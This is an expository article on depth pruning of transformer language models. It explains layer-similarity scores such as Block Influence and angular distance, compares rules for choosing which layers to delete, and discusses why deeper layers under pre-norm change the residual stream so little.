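# Layer-similarity scores and layer pruning in transformer language models

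## What does it mean to call a transformer layer redundant?

Depth pruning means deleting whole layers from a trained neural network and joining the remaining layers, which makes the model smaller and faster. For large language models, engineers often choose which layers to delete with a similarity score, which measures how much a layer changes the direction of the vectors passing through it. A layer that hardly changes their direction is a candidate for deletion. Two papers made the method popular. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, removed about a quarter of the layers from four models, which kept 85% to 92% of their average benchmark results. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed up to roughly half the layers of one large model before its accuracy on question-answering tests collapsed.

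Researchers often call such layers redundant. The word covers several different claims, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another. To see why, one needs to know how a transformer is built and what happens inside it when a layer is removed.

### The residual stream

Most large language models are decoder-only transformers. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position they use the tokens so far to output a probability for every possible next token. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers, and the larger Llama-2-70B has 80. The vector's value at a given token and depth is called the hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into the next-token probabilities.

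Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information from the hidden states of earlier tokens into that of the current token. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer is a small feed-forward network that works on each token's hidden state separately. Each sublayer computes an update vector and adds it to the hidden state rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and describes the sublayers as reading from it and writing to it.

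With both sublayers folded into one function $f$, the step across a layer is

$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + f(x^{(\ell)}, \theta^{(\ell)})$$

where $x^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state that enters layer $\ell$ and $\theta^{(\ell)}$ stands for that layer's weights. Applying the equation over and over, from the first layer to the last of $L$ layers, gives a sum:

$$x^{(L)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} f(x^{(\ell)}, \theta^{(\ell)})$$

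On a quick reading this makes deletion look safe. The final hidden state of Llama-2-70B is a sum of 81 vectors, and losing one of 81 ought not to matter much. As Gromov and colleagues point out, that might hold if the terms were independent, with every layer working directly on the original input $x^{(0)}$. They are not independent. Writing $f_0$ and $f_1$ for the first two layers, a two-layer model computes

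$$x^{(2)} = x^{(0)} + f_0(x^{(0)}) + f_1\big(x^{(0)} + f_0(x^{(0)})\big)$$

In a two-layer model, the output of the first layer appears twice, once as a term of its own and once inside the input to the second layer. In a three-layer model it appears four times, and each further layer doubles the count.

### What deletion does

In code, deletion is trivial. The layers sit in a list, and the engineer makes a new list without the unwanted entries. No weight in the surviving layers changes. The hidden state that would have entered the deleted layer goes straight into the next one, so that after the deletion of layer $\ell-1$ the following layer computes

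$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell-1)} + f(x^{(\ell-1)}, \theta^{(\ell)})$$

The two-layer model shows what this costs. Without its first layer it outputs $x^{(0)} + f_1(x^{(0)})$. Subtract that from the intact output and the difference is

$$f_0(x^{(0)}) + \Big[f_1\big(x^{(0)} + f_0(x^{(0)})\big) - f_1(x^{(0)})\Big]$$

The term outside the brackets is the deleted layer's own contribution, now missing from the sum. The bracketed part is the change in the surviving layer's output caused by its different input. The surviving layer was trained only on vectors that the deleted layer had already updated.

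Gromov and colleagues expect this mismatch to be very damaging in general, but mild where the deleted layer's output was close to its input, since the next layer then receives nearly the vector it would have received. This is the rationale for choosing layers by similarity. They also predict that deleting an early layer does more harm than deleting a late one, because every later layer works, directly or indirectly, on the altered hidden state. The number of mismatches matters too, and deleting ten scattered layers can create ten, while deleting ten neighbouring layers creates one.

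### Layer deletion before large language models

Researchers deleted layers from smaller networks before they tried it on large language models. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted single blocks from a trained 54-block image classifier with the same additive structure as a transformer. Without retraining, performance did not change noticeably, except for a modest drop when they deleted one of the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. Deleting any one layer from VGG, an older design with no additive path around its layers, reduced performance to chance. Their explanation was that a residual network of $n$ blocks contains $2^n$ routes from input to output, since a signal can pass through or around each block, and deleting one block leaves half of the routes intact. In *On the Effect of Dropping Layers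 of Pre-trained Transformer Models*, Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020) dropped layers from BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, language models with 12 layers, and fine-tuned the remaining layers on each task. Dropping the top six layers of BERT cut it from 110 to 66 million parameters and lowered its average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, by 2.91 points. They also tried choosing layers by the cosine similarity of input and output, which is the basic idea behind the later scores. In March 2024, Men and colleagues and Gromov and colleagues separately applied similarity-based deletion to large language models with billions of parameters, and tested the pruned models without fine-tuning them for each task.

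### How researchers measure the damage

Perplexity is the most direct measure, and it needs nothing but ordinary text. At every position the model gives some probability to the token that in fact comes next. Perplexity averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities over $N$ tokens and exponentiates the result:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})\Big)$$

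Lower perplexity is better. A model that was always certain and always right would score 1, and one that guessed evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would score 32,000. Men and colleagues measured 7.60 for the intact Llama-2-7B on samples from PG19, a collection of books, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 13% for the right token. Some papers instead report cross-entropy loss, which is the average before exponentiation. Both measures include every token, so a small drop in the right token's probability raises them even if the model's first choice stays the same.

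Multiple-choice scoring is much coarser. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) give the model a question with four options and a prompt that ends in "Answer:". They take whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the model's answer, so the model doesn't write any text. If pruning cuts the probability of the right letter from 90% to 30%, the answer is still marked correct as long as no other letter goes above 30%.

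Random guessing scores about 25% on a four-option test such as MMLU. This floor is easy to forget because the pruning literature often reports retention, which is the pruned model's score as a share of the original's. Men and colleagues measured Llama-2-7B's MMLU score at 45.39%. If pruning reduced the model to random guessing, its retention would still be 55%.

A multiple-choice score also depends on both knowledge and the ability to handle the format. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, beat chance on MMLU questions only when the scoring used the text of the answers instead of their letters. Only the largest of three Chinchilla models beat chance on an artificial test that required no factual knowledge, just picking the option that matched a given token. So a pruned model that falls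 to 25% may have lost the facts or the ability to match an answer to its letter, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

In a generative benchmark, the model writes its answer token by token, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so an early error can spoil everything after it. As an illustration, if each token of a 100-token solution carried an independent 1% risk of a fatal error, only about 37% of solutions would avoid one. Real errors are not independent, and models sometimes recover from them. Men and colleagues speculate that accumulated errors are one reason deletion hurt performance more on their generative tasks than on their multiple-choice ones. Guessing also doesn't help on generative benchmarks, where a model that writes noise scores about zero.

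Five benchmarks recur in the work on layer pruning, two of them multiple-choice:

- MMLU, the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, covers knowledge and problem solving in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law.
- HellaSwag, which Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) introduced in *HellaSwag*, tests common sense by asking which of four endings fits an everyday scene or a how-to text; people get about 96% right.

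The other three are generative:

- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, tests multi-step arithmetic with 8,500 grade-school word problems, whose standard solutions take two to eight calculations according to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022).
- HumanEval+ tests programming: the model writes short Python functions from a description, and the evaluator runs them against a large set of test cases.
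- XSum tests summarisation, asking for a single new sentence that tells what an article is about.

### Three claims in one word

A paper that calls a layer redundant may mean that the layer changes its input little. To check this, one runs the intact model on a sample of text, called a calibration set, and compares the vectors that enter the layer with those that leave it. This does not require deleting the layer or running a benchmark. Men and colleagues measure the change with a score called Block Influence, and Gromov and colleagues use angular distance. The result can depend on the sample.

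The paper may instead mean that deleting the layer leaves a test score intact. This is a claim about the altered model, and it depends on the test, the size of the drop tolerated, and whether healing is allowed, which is a short round of further training to repair the join. The score may drop even if the layer changes its input only slightly. For example, in 2020 Sajjad and colleagues tested a similarity rule that picked layers 3 and 5 of BERT at its strictest setting, and layers 3, 5, 8 and 9 at a looser one. Dropping layers by this rule worked poorly on BERT, even with fine-tuning afterwards. In XLNet, the same rule picked layers near the top, and dropping them worked well.

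One way a small change to the residual stream could matter is if a later attention head depends on it. Elhage and colleagues explain that a head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer, often works on only 64 or 128 dimensions of a far larger space. A layer could write a short vector into exactly the dimensions that a later head uses. The vector would barely change the direction of the whole hidden state, but the later head would still need it. Nobody has shown whether this is what went wrong in BERT.

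The strongest reading of "redundant" is that the model does not use the layer. The relevant concept is causal necessity. A layer is causally necessary for a behaviour if removing the layer's contribution, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged, makes the behaviour fail. If a behaviour survives deletion of the layer without healing, the layer was not causally necessary for that behaviour, though it may still be necessary for others. The inference is weaker with healing, because healing also changes the rest of the model.

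A layer can be unnecessary for the behaviour tested and still be used. Veit and colleagues could delete almost any single block from their image network without noticeable harm, yet the error rose steadily as they deleted more blocks at random. If all those blocks had been unused, deleting many of them would not have raised the error. A more natural reading is that the blocks contributed, but the others could compensate for the loss of any one of them. When deleting a layer does cause harm, the task may still not require what that layer computed. The surviving layers may have broken down because their input was unfamiliar, which is the bracketed term in the two-layer example.

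The 2024 papers differ in how much they conclude. Men and colleagues suggest that layers that change the hidden state only slightly "contribute little to the model's overall function", and they support this with perplexity and benchmark scores after deletion. Gromov and colleagues start from a narrower inference, that if a model still answers a benchmark's questions without a certain layer, that layer's weights are not necessary for storing the knowledge needed to answer them. They also ask whether the deeper layers are useless. Because their pruned model got worse at mathematics, they suggest that those layers serve reasoning more than storing facts.

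## How do similarity scores rank layers, and how are layers then removed?

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, and there are about 28 million ways to choose nine of them to remove, too many to test one by one. A similarity score avoids this search because engineers can compute it from the intact model alone. The two popular scores both start from the angle between two hidden states, but they compare different hidden states, and the deletion rules based on them can pick different layers.

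### Block Influence and angular distance

Block Influence (BI) scores a single layer. For each token, Men and colleagues take the cosine similarity of the vector that enters the layer and the vector that leaves it, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. BI is one minus the average:

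$$\mathrm{BI}_\ell = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{X,t}\left[\frac{x_t^{(\ell)} \cdot x_t^{(\ell+1)}}{\|x_t^{(\ell)}\|\,\|x_t^{(\ell+1)}\|}\right]$$

The average runs over all texts $X$ in the calibration set and all token positions $t$ in them.

Gromov and colleagues turn the cosine into an angle and divide by $\pi$, so that 0 means the same direction, 0.5 a right angle and 1 the opposite direction. They measure it across a run of $n$ layers, and only at the final token $T$ of each text:

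$$d = \frac{\arccos c}{\pi}$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity between $x_T^{(\ell)}$ and $x_T^{(\ell+n)}$, the final token's hidden states before and after the run of layers. Gromov and colleagues average the result over many texts.

For example, suppose a two-dimensional hidden state enters a layer as (10, 0). The layer adds the update (0, 2), so the output is (10, 2). The cosine similarity between input and output is $100/(10\sqrt{104}) \approx 0.981$, so BI is 0.019. The angle between them is about 11.3 degrees, which gives an angular distance of 0.063.

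Even at a BI of 0.019, the update is a fifth as long as the input. When the angle between a layer's input and output is small, BI shrinks with the square of that angle, so halving the angle cuts the score to a quarter. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) classifies layers with cosine similarities above 0.95 as "idle", but a layer at 0.95 still adds a vector at least 31% as long as its input.

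Doubling both vectors in the example, to (20, 0) and (0, 4), changes neither score. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models*, chose cosine similarity for this reason, because hidden states tend to get longer with depth and this affects other measures of similarity. The same doubling raises the dot product of input and output from 100 to 400, which would make the inputs and outputs of deeper layers look more similar, and raises the straight-line distance between them from 2 to 4, which would make them look less similar.

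A layer that only rescales its input scores zero, but deleting it may still do harm. If (10, 0) enters and (20, 0) leaves, BI and angular distance are both 0. The next layer normalises the length of its input before computing anything, so it would produce the same update after the deletion, but that update would be added to a vector half as long. An update of (0, 2) turns (20, 0) by 5.7 degrees and (10, 0) by 11.3. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Prune & Comp* that every layer of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B increased the magnitude of the hidden state, with the largest increase, above 70%, in an early layer.

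Papers also differ in whether a high BI marks a layer to keep or to delete, so comparing their scores requires checking the definition. *Prune & Comp* defines BI as the cosine similarity, so a high BI marks a layer for deletion. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original definition, which is one minus the cosine similarity. A BI of 0.98 therefore means a nearly unchanged direction in *Prune & Comp*, but a turn of nearly a right angle under the original definition.

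For a single token, BI (with its original sign) and angular distance always rank layers in the same order, but their averages over tokens can rank them differently. Suppose layer A turns one token in ten by 90 degrees and leaves the rest unchanged, while layer B turns every token by 20 degrees. B looks more expendable by BI (0.06, against 0.10 for A), but A looks more expendable by mean angular distance (0.05, against 0.11 for B). Gromov and colleagues did not expect the choice between angle and cosine to matter much, and it shouldn't for layers that turn all tokens by similar amounts.

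### Sorting single layers or choosing a run

The ShortGPT procedure of Men and colleagues ranks layers one at a time:

1. Run the intact model on a calibration set of unlabelled text.
2. Record the hidden states that enter and leave each layer, and compute each layer's BI.
3. Sort the layers from lowest BI to highest.
4. Delete as many as desired from the low end, wherever they lie in the stack.

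Gromov and colleagues treat the deleted layers as one unit:

1. Fix the number of layers to delete, $n$.
2. For every possible starting layer $\ell$, compute the angular distance between the hidden state entering layer $\ell$ and the one entering layer $\ell+n$.
3. Find the starting layer $\ell^*$ with the smallest distance.
4. Delete layers $\ell^*$ to $\ell^*+n-1$ and join the rest.
5. Heal the model if needed.

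A model with $L$ layers has $L-n+1$ runs of $n$ consecutive layers, and all of them can be scored from the same recorded hidden states. The best run is chosen separately for each $n$, so the best run of six layers may not contain the best run of five. Chen, Hu and colleagues use the same rule, with the cosine averaged over all tokens.

An invented six-layer model shows how the two rules can give different results. To keep the geometry simple, all its hidden states lie in one plane, and a given layer turns every token's hidden state by the same angle, positive in one direction and negative in the other. An engineer wants to delete two of the layers.

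| Layer | Turn | BI | Two-layer run starting here | Net turn | Angular distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +40° | 0.234 | 1–2 | +46° | 0.256 |
| 2 | +6° | 0.005 | 2–3 | +26° | 0.144 |
| 3 | +20° | 0.060 | 3–4 | +2° | 0.011 |
| 4 | −18° | 0.049 | 4–5 | −10° | 0.056 |
| 5 | +8° | 0.010 | 5–6 | +38° | 0.211 |
| 6 | +30° | 0.134 | none | | |

ShortGPT deletes layers 2 and 5, which have the lowest BI. The rule of Gromov and colleagues deletes layers 3 and 4. Each of those turns the hidden state more than layer 2 or layer 5 does, but their turns almost cancel, which no single-layer score can show. Deleting 3 and 4 also leaves one join between layers that were not adjacent before, while deleting 2 and 5 leaves two. However, a rule that removes only consecutive layers has to skip low-scoring layers whose neighbours score high.

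ShortGPT deleted nine consecutive layers from Llama-2-7B, numbers 21 to 29, and the layers it deleted from Llama-2-13B and two Baichuan models were also consecutive. The difference between removing the lowest-ranked layers and removing a single block therefore hardly arose in these models. The list of deleted layers for Llama-2-7B ends with 21 and then 22. If the list gives the order of deletion, stopping after eight layers would have left layer 22 in place between deleted layers 21 and 23.

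Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared the two rules, averaging over all tokens for both so that only the selection differed. On Llama-2-7B, the perplexities matched to two decimals on three texts after both seven and nine deletions, so both rules almost certainly selected the same layers. On Llama-3-8B, the results differed. After five deletions, the average perplexity was 28.73 with BI and 27.56 with the contiguous run, compared with 8.54 for the intact model. After seven, it was 58.43 with BI and 2,839.30 with the run. BI also did better on Qwen3-8B, where deleting seven of 36 layers preserved 84.79% of the original question-answering average, compared with 76.00% for the run. Removing the contiguous run whose ends are most similar is therefore not always the safest choice, even though it creates only one join.

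### Choices the formulas leave open

The engineer has to choose a calibration text. Men and colleagues used books, Gromov and colleagues 10,000 samples of web text, and Chen, Hu and colleagues 500 samples from a mixed pretraining set. Chen, Hu and colleagues report that cosine similarity always selected the same layers on different pretraining data, whereas choosing layers by the rise in perplexity after deletion gave results that depended heavily on the text. This suggests that the choice matters little for cosine similarity when the text is general pretraining data, but the finding doesn't cover a calibration set made up only of, say, mathematics. Gromov and colleagues suggest measuring distances on the task's own data if the pruned model will be fine-tuned for that task, which makes sense only if the text can change which layers are chosen.

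The scores also differ in which tokens they use. Gromov and colleagues use the final token because only its hidden state can reflect the whole text. BI averages over all tokens, so the second token of a book has the same weight as the two-thousandth, even though the second has almost no context. Averaging yields far more measurements from the same text. The 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens in *Prune & Comp* contain 262,144 tokens, but only 128 final ones.

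The unit of deletion can also be smaller than a layer. He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, apply the same score to each attention or MLP sublayer. For attention it is

$$S = 1 - \cos\big(x,\; x + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x))\big)$$

where LayerNorm is the normalisation step in front of the sublayer, which they delete along with it. The second vector has to include the residual stream. In the earlier example, comparing (10, 0) with the bare update (0, 2) gives a cosine of 0 and a score of 1, as if the sublayer had changed everything. Comparing it with the sum gives 0.019.

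When components were chosen by this score, removing attention sublayers reduced test performance much less than removing MLP sublayers or whole layers. Llama-2-13B averaged 68.2 on eight multiple-choice tests. Its average fell to 60.7 after deleting eight whole layers, 61.9 after deleting eight MLP sublayers, and 68.1 after deleting eight attention sublayers. Mistral-7B started at 70.3 and fell to 58.6, 53.4 and 69.8, respectively.

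Removing eight attention sublayers takes out less of the model than removing eight layers, so comparing the two favors attention removal. Attention removal still does better when the goal is speed. With 16 attention sublayers removed, Llama-2-13B ran 1.29 times as fast as before and averaged 66.1, while removing eight layers gave a speedup of 1.24 and an average of 60.7. *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, a later version of the work, reports a 43.4% speedup with a 1.8% drop in performance on LLaMA-3-70B. Removing attention is a poor way to reduce the number of parameters, because most of them are in the MLPs. Sok and colleagues calculate that cutting Gemma-3-4B, a Google model, by 12.5% means removing either four whole layers or 23 of its 34 attention sublayers. Removing the attention sublayers did far more damage, although the study ranked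 them by how much attention goes to the first token of the text, not by similarity.

Finally, the engineer can compute the scores once or recompute them after every deletion. ShortGPT computes them once, as do He and colleagues, who wanted to avoid the overhead of repeated rounds. But each deletion changes the input to every later layer, so scores from the intact model go out of date. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues deleted seven layers of Llama-3-8B by BI, rescoring after each deletion gave an average perplexity of 38.37, compared with 58.43 when they scored only once. However, they point out that rescoring measures an already damaged model in every round after the first.

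### BI against other ways of ranking layers

Men and colleagues compared BI with three alternatives. The first, sequential order, deletes layers from the first upwards. The second, reverse order, deletes them from the last downwards. Reverse order gives the same ranking as deleting the layers with the largest hidden-state norms first, because these norms grow with depth.

The third alternative, relative magnitude, comes from earlier work on initialising small models from larger ones. It scores a layer by

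$$\left\|\frac{f(x)}{x + f(x)}\right\|$$

and deletes the layers with the lowest values. Read as a ratio of lengths, this is about 0.196 for the running example. A layer that doubles its input without turning it gets 0.5, although its BI is 0, so relative magnitude does register a change of length.

Men and colleagues measured perplexity and MMLU as they deleted more and more layers from Llama-2. BI did best overall, and they call relative magnitude "highly competitive". Reverse order scored well on MMLU but gave relatively poor perplexity. Sequential order wrongly treats shallow layers as less important than deep ones, since they found shallow layers to be more important. In a similar test on Llama-2-7B with healing, Gromov and colleagues found that their similarity rule clearly beat both random deletion and deletion of the shallowest layers on MMLU.

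Men and colleagues' version of reverse order deletes the last layer first, which partly explains its poor perplexity. Deleting that layer alone raised the perplexity of Llama-2-7B from 7.60 to 13.37. BI never selected the last layer in any of their four main models, and Gromov and colleagues found that runs of layers containing it had the largest or nearly the largest angular distances. So some of BI's advantage may come from keeping the last layer. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gromov and colleagues tried a reverse order that also keeps it, and on Llama-2-70B the loss rose quickly even after small cuts, unless they healed the model. MMLU accuracy fell quickly too, which doesn't fit well with the good MMLU results that Men and colleagues saw for reverse order.

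Sok and colleagues repeated the comparison on newer models. They kept the first and last layers under every rule and used no healing. The table gives average accuracy over eight multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 34%.

| Model | Share removed | Intact | Early layers first | Late layers first | Lowest BI first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8% | 33.4% | 43.9% | 45.6% |
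| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9% | 40.0% | 54.1% | 54.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6% | 34.0% | 46.6% | 34.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3% | 32.3% | 42.6% | 38.0% |

Deleting early layers first gave the worst results for all four models. BI did slightly better than deleting late layers first at the smaller cut, but worse at the larger cut, which was applied to the two larger models. There, BI reduced Gemma-3-12B to about chance accuracy. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, followed the same pattern. On Gemma-3-4B it was 20.82 with BI and 45.68 with late layers deleted first, but on Gemma-3-12B it was over 300 million with BI and 191 with late layers deleted first. The table has no model at both cuts, so we can't tell from it whether the size of the cut or the choice of model made the difference.

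## Why do deep layers change the residual stream so little?

In most models, the similarity scores are lowest in the deeper part of the stack, so deleting layers by BI removes many of the same layers as deleting the latest ones first. Researchers have offered two explanations. One is that the residual stream vector gets longer with depth, so each update changes its direction less. The other is that many deep attention heads have little left to do.

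### The depth profile

Gromov and colleagues measured angular distances in seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama-2 and Qwen families plus Mistral-7B and Phi-2. For each model they drew a heat map of the distances, with the starting layer of a run on one axis and the length of the run on the other. They rescaled each row, which holds all runs of one length, to range from 0 to 1. A map therefore shows which run of a given length turns the hidden state least in that model, but it can't be used to compare the size of the turn between models.

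The smallest distances are generally in the deeper part of the maps, but there are exceptions. In Phi-2, and for the longest runs in Llama-2-7B, the last few layers seem to matter, not just the last. The Qwen models have "islands" of high similarity among their shallow layers. Gromov and colleagues think these islands explain why the Qwen models tolerated less pruning than the others, presumably because the similarity rule then deletes shallow layers.

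The final layer is an exception, with large distances. Men and colleagues deleted its two sublayers separately from Llama-2-7B. Perplexity rose from 7.60 to 7.65 without the last attention sublayer, and to 12.35 without the last MLP, so nearly all of the damage from deleting the layer comes from its MLP. They interpret this MLP as part of the token classifier, the step that turns the final hidden state into next-token probabilities. That is plausible because no later layer uses the last layer's output, but the test covers only one model and 100 samples from books.

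### Why a longer stream turns less

Most large language models use pre-norm, which *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) describes as the default. Each sublayer normalises a copy of the hidden state, computes an update from the copy, and adds the update to the original:

$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + g\big(\mathrm{Norm}(x^{(\ell)})\big)$$

A common choice is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so the length of the update depends on the sublayer's weights and not on the length of the stream. But nothing shortens the stream itself, and the updates pile up. The older design, post-norm, normalises after the addition, so the stream has about the same length after every layer:

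$$x^{(\ell+1)} = \mathrm{Norm}\big(x^{(\ell)} + g(x^{(\ell)})\big)$$

Men and colleagues use this difference to explain the high similarity of deep layers. They start from a lemma that Xiong and colleagues proved in 2020 for pre-norm transformers with random initial weights. After $\ell$ layers, the expected squared length of a hidden state with $d$ entries lies between $(1+\ell/2)d$ and $(1+3\ell/2)d$. The squared length grows in proportion to depth, so the length grows roughly as $\sqrt{\ell}$. Intuitively, random updates are nearly perpendicular to the stream, and the squared lengths of perpendicular vectors add by the Pythagorean theorem.

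Write $x$ for the stream entering a layer and $f$ for the update. The cosine similarity between input and output is

$$\cos = \frac{x\cdot(x+f)}{\|x\|\,\|x+f\|} = \frac{\|x\|}{\|x+f\|} + \frac{x\cdot f}{\|x\|\,\|x+f\|} \;\ge\; \frac{\|x\|-\|f\|}{\|x+f\|}$$

The inequality holds because $x \cdot f$ is at least $-\|x\|\|f\|$, the value it takes when the update $f$ points in the opposite direction to $x$. As depth increases, $\|x\|$ grows like $\sqrt{\ell}$ while $\|f\|$ stays bounded, so the right-hand side tends to 1 and BI tends to 0.

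Suppose the stream starts as a vector of length 1, and every layer adds another vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream so far. Layer $\ell$ then receives a vector of length $\sqrt{\ell}$ and outputs one of length $\sqrt{\ell+1}$. The cosine similarity between its input and output is $\sqrt{\ell/(\ell+1)}$, which approaches 1 as $\ell$ grows.

| Layer | Length of input | Length of update | BI | Angular distance |
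|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.293 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1 | 0.047 | 0.097 |
| 31 | 5.57 | 1 | 0.016 | 0.057 |

Every layer adds an update of the same size, and each update makes up the same share of the final sum. Yet BI falls about eighteenfold between layer 1 and layer 31. Angular distance falls only by a factor of about 4.4, because BI is roughly proportional to the square of the angle when the angle is small. An engineer who read BI as a measure of how much each layer writes would wrongly conclude that layer 31 does almost nothing.

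The proof covers only random initialisation, as Men and colleagues acknowledge. After training, a deep layer can write longer updates, or updates that point along the stream or against it, and then the bound on $\|f\|$ no longer has to hold. The argument also wrongly predicts that the score keeps falling through the last layer, when in real models it jumps there. The argument therefore shows that we should expect low scores in deep layers before training, but experiments are needed to tell whether the same cause is at work in trained models.

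### What happens under post-norm

If the growing stream is the cause, post-norm models should not have the same depth profile. Men and colleagues trained two 32-layer models, one pre-norm and one post-norm, and tracked the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output. Similarity tended to be higher in the pre-norm model, but the post-norm run diverged after about 26 billion of the planned 200 billion tokens, so the comparison covers only the early part of training.

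Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison at a smaller scale in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*. They trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they normalised. With pre-norm, angular distance fell with depth, and deleting almost any single layer after the first did negligible harm. With post-norm, early layers were similar to each other and could be deleted with little harm, while deep layers were distinct and deleting them did substantial harm. This is the best evidence that the position of the normalisation shapes the depth profile, though the models have only 12 layers and are tiny by current standards.

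Sun and colleagues also measured the stream's variance during training, which is roughly its squared length divided by its number of entries. In the pre-norm model, the variance in the shallow layers stayed fairly stable over 10,000 training steps. In the deeper layers it rose sharply after about 2,000 steps and reached 175 in the last layer. Much of the growth is therefore learned, so the argument from random weights doesn't explain it.

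Their own theory concerns the derivative of a layer's output with respect to its input:

$$\frac{\partial x^{(\ell+1)}}{\partial x^{(\ell)}} = I + \frac{\partial g}{\partial\,\mathrm{Norm}(x)}\cdot\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Norm}(x)}{\partial x}$$

The last factor shrinks as the stream gets longer, because a change of fixed size hardly affects the direction of a long vector. The derivative therefore approaches the identity matrix $I$. Sun and colleagues conclude that deep layers act nearly as identity maps, and they show derivatives close to $I$ in the deep layers of Llama-2-7B. They state in their abstract that the variance grows exponentially with depth, but their lemma only shows that the growth is between linear and exponential, and it assumes independent, normally distributed weights and hidden states.

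A layer whose derivative is the identity isn't necessarily an identity map. If a layer adds the same large vector to every input, its derivative is exactly the identity, but it still changes the residual stream. A derivative close to the identity therefore shows that the layer's update changes little with its input, but not that the update is small.

### Training deep layers to do more

Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, a small change that multiplies the normalised input of layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. In their 130-million-parameter model, this capped the variance at about 25 and perplexity fell from 26.73 to 25.76. Perplexity fell from 17.02 to 15.71 in a 1-billion-parameter model. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50.

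In the smallest model, Sun and colleagues also found that the deep layers did more, in that deleting one now reduced accuracy more on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and the losses were spread more evenly across the layers. Most layers also had angular distances above 0.6 from their neighbours. Taken literally, that is a turn of more than 108 degrees at each of these layers, which is hard to believe of a residual network. The distances in this map may have been rescaled to range from 0 to 1, as they were in the maps for the other small models.

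The reason for this effect isn't obvious, because the scaling alone makes deep layers add less to the stream. In the orthogonal example, suppose each update shrinks in proportion to the layer's input, so that layer $\ell$ adds a vector of length $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. The stream then grows more slowly, but the smaller updates outweigh this, and the BI of layer 31 drops from 0.016 to about 0.003. Any gain in the deep layers must therefore come from what they learn under the scaling, which we can't predict from the norm-growth argument.

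Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) did not find this gain in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*. They trained models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 200 and 400 billion tokens, and read out a prediction after every layer through a small trained adapter to see how early the prediction settles. On a synthetic reasoning task, the ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18. The version with LayerNorm Scaling peaked even earlier, which is the opposite of the method's aim, and its loss was no better (1.97 against 1.96). Sun and colleagues had tested layer deletion on a model trained on only 2.2 billion tokens, so the benefit may fade with longer training, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

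Kapl and colleagues made the late layers contribute more by changing the training schedule. They started with a shallow model and repeatedly inserted copies of its middle layers during training. In the resulting models, accuracy kept rising up to the last layer, and skipping late layers did more damage than in the ordinary model. The better of their two variants matched the loss of the ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model and scored 18.59 on maths word problems, compared with 13.75 for the ordinary model. These models also use pre-norm, so pre-norm evidently doesn't force deep layers to do little, though it may make that easy.

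The 2026 follow-ups mostly measure depth in other ways. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained pre-norm models of 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers with the same width. They replaced each layer with its best linear approximation and counted the layer as useful if the loss rose by more than 10%. In their text, they report that the useful share falls from 0.75 at 12 layers to 0.53 at 32, but their table lists 12 of 12 layers and 18 of 32 as effective, which would be 1.00 and 0.56. Either way, the share falls while the number of useful layers rises, and the deepest model still had the lowest perplexity (13.47, compared with 13.72 for the shallowest). The test detects nonlinear computation, so it would miss a layer that does important linear computation.

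Muhtar and colleagues also found that several kinds of sparsity were associated with lower variance and more useful layers. These included stronger weight decay, which pushes small weights towards zero, and mixture-of-experts layers, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A recipe combining such measures raised a 32-layer model's accuracy by 4.6 points.

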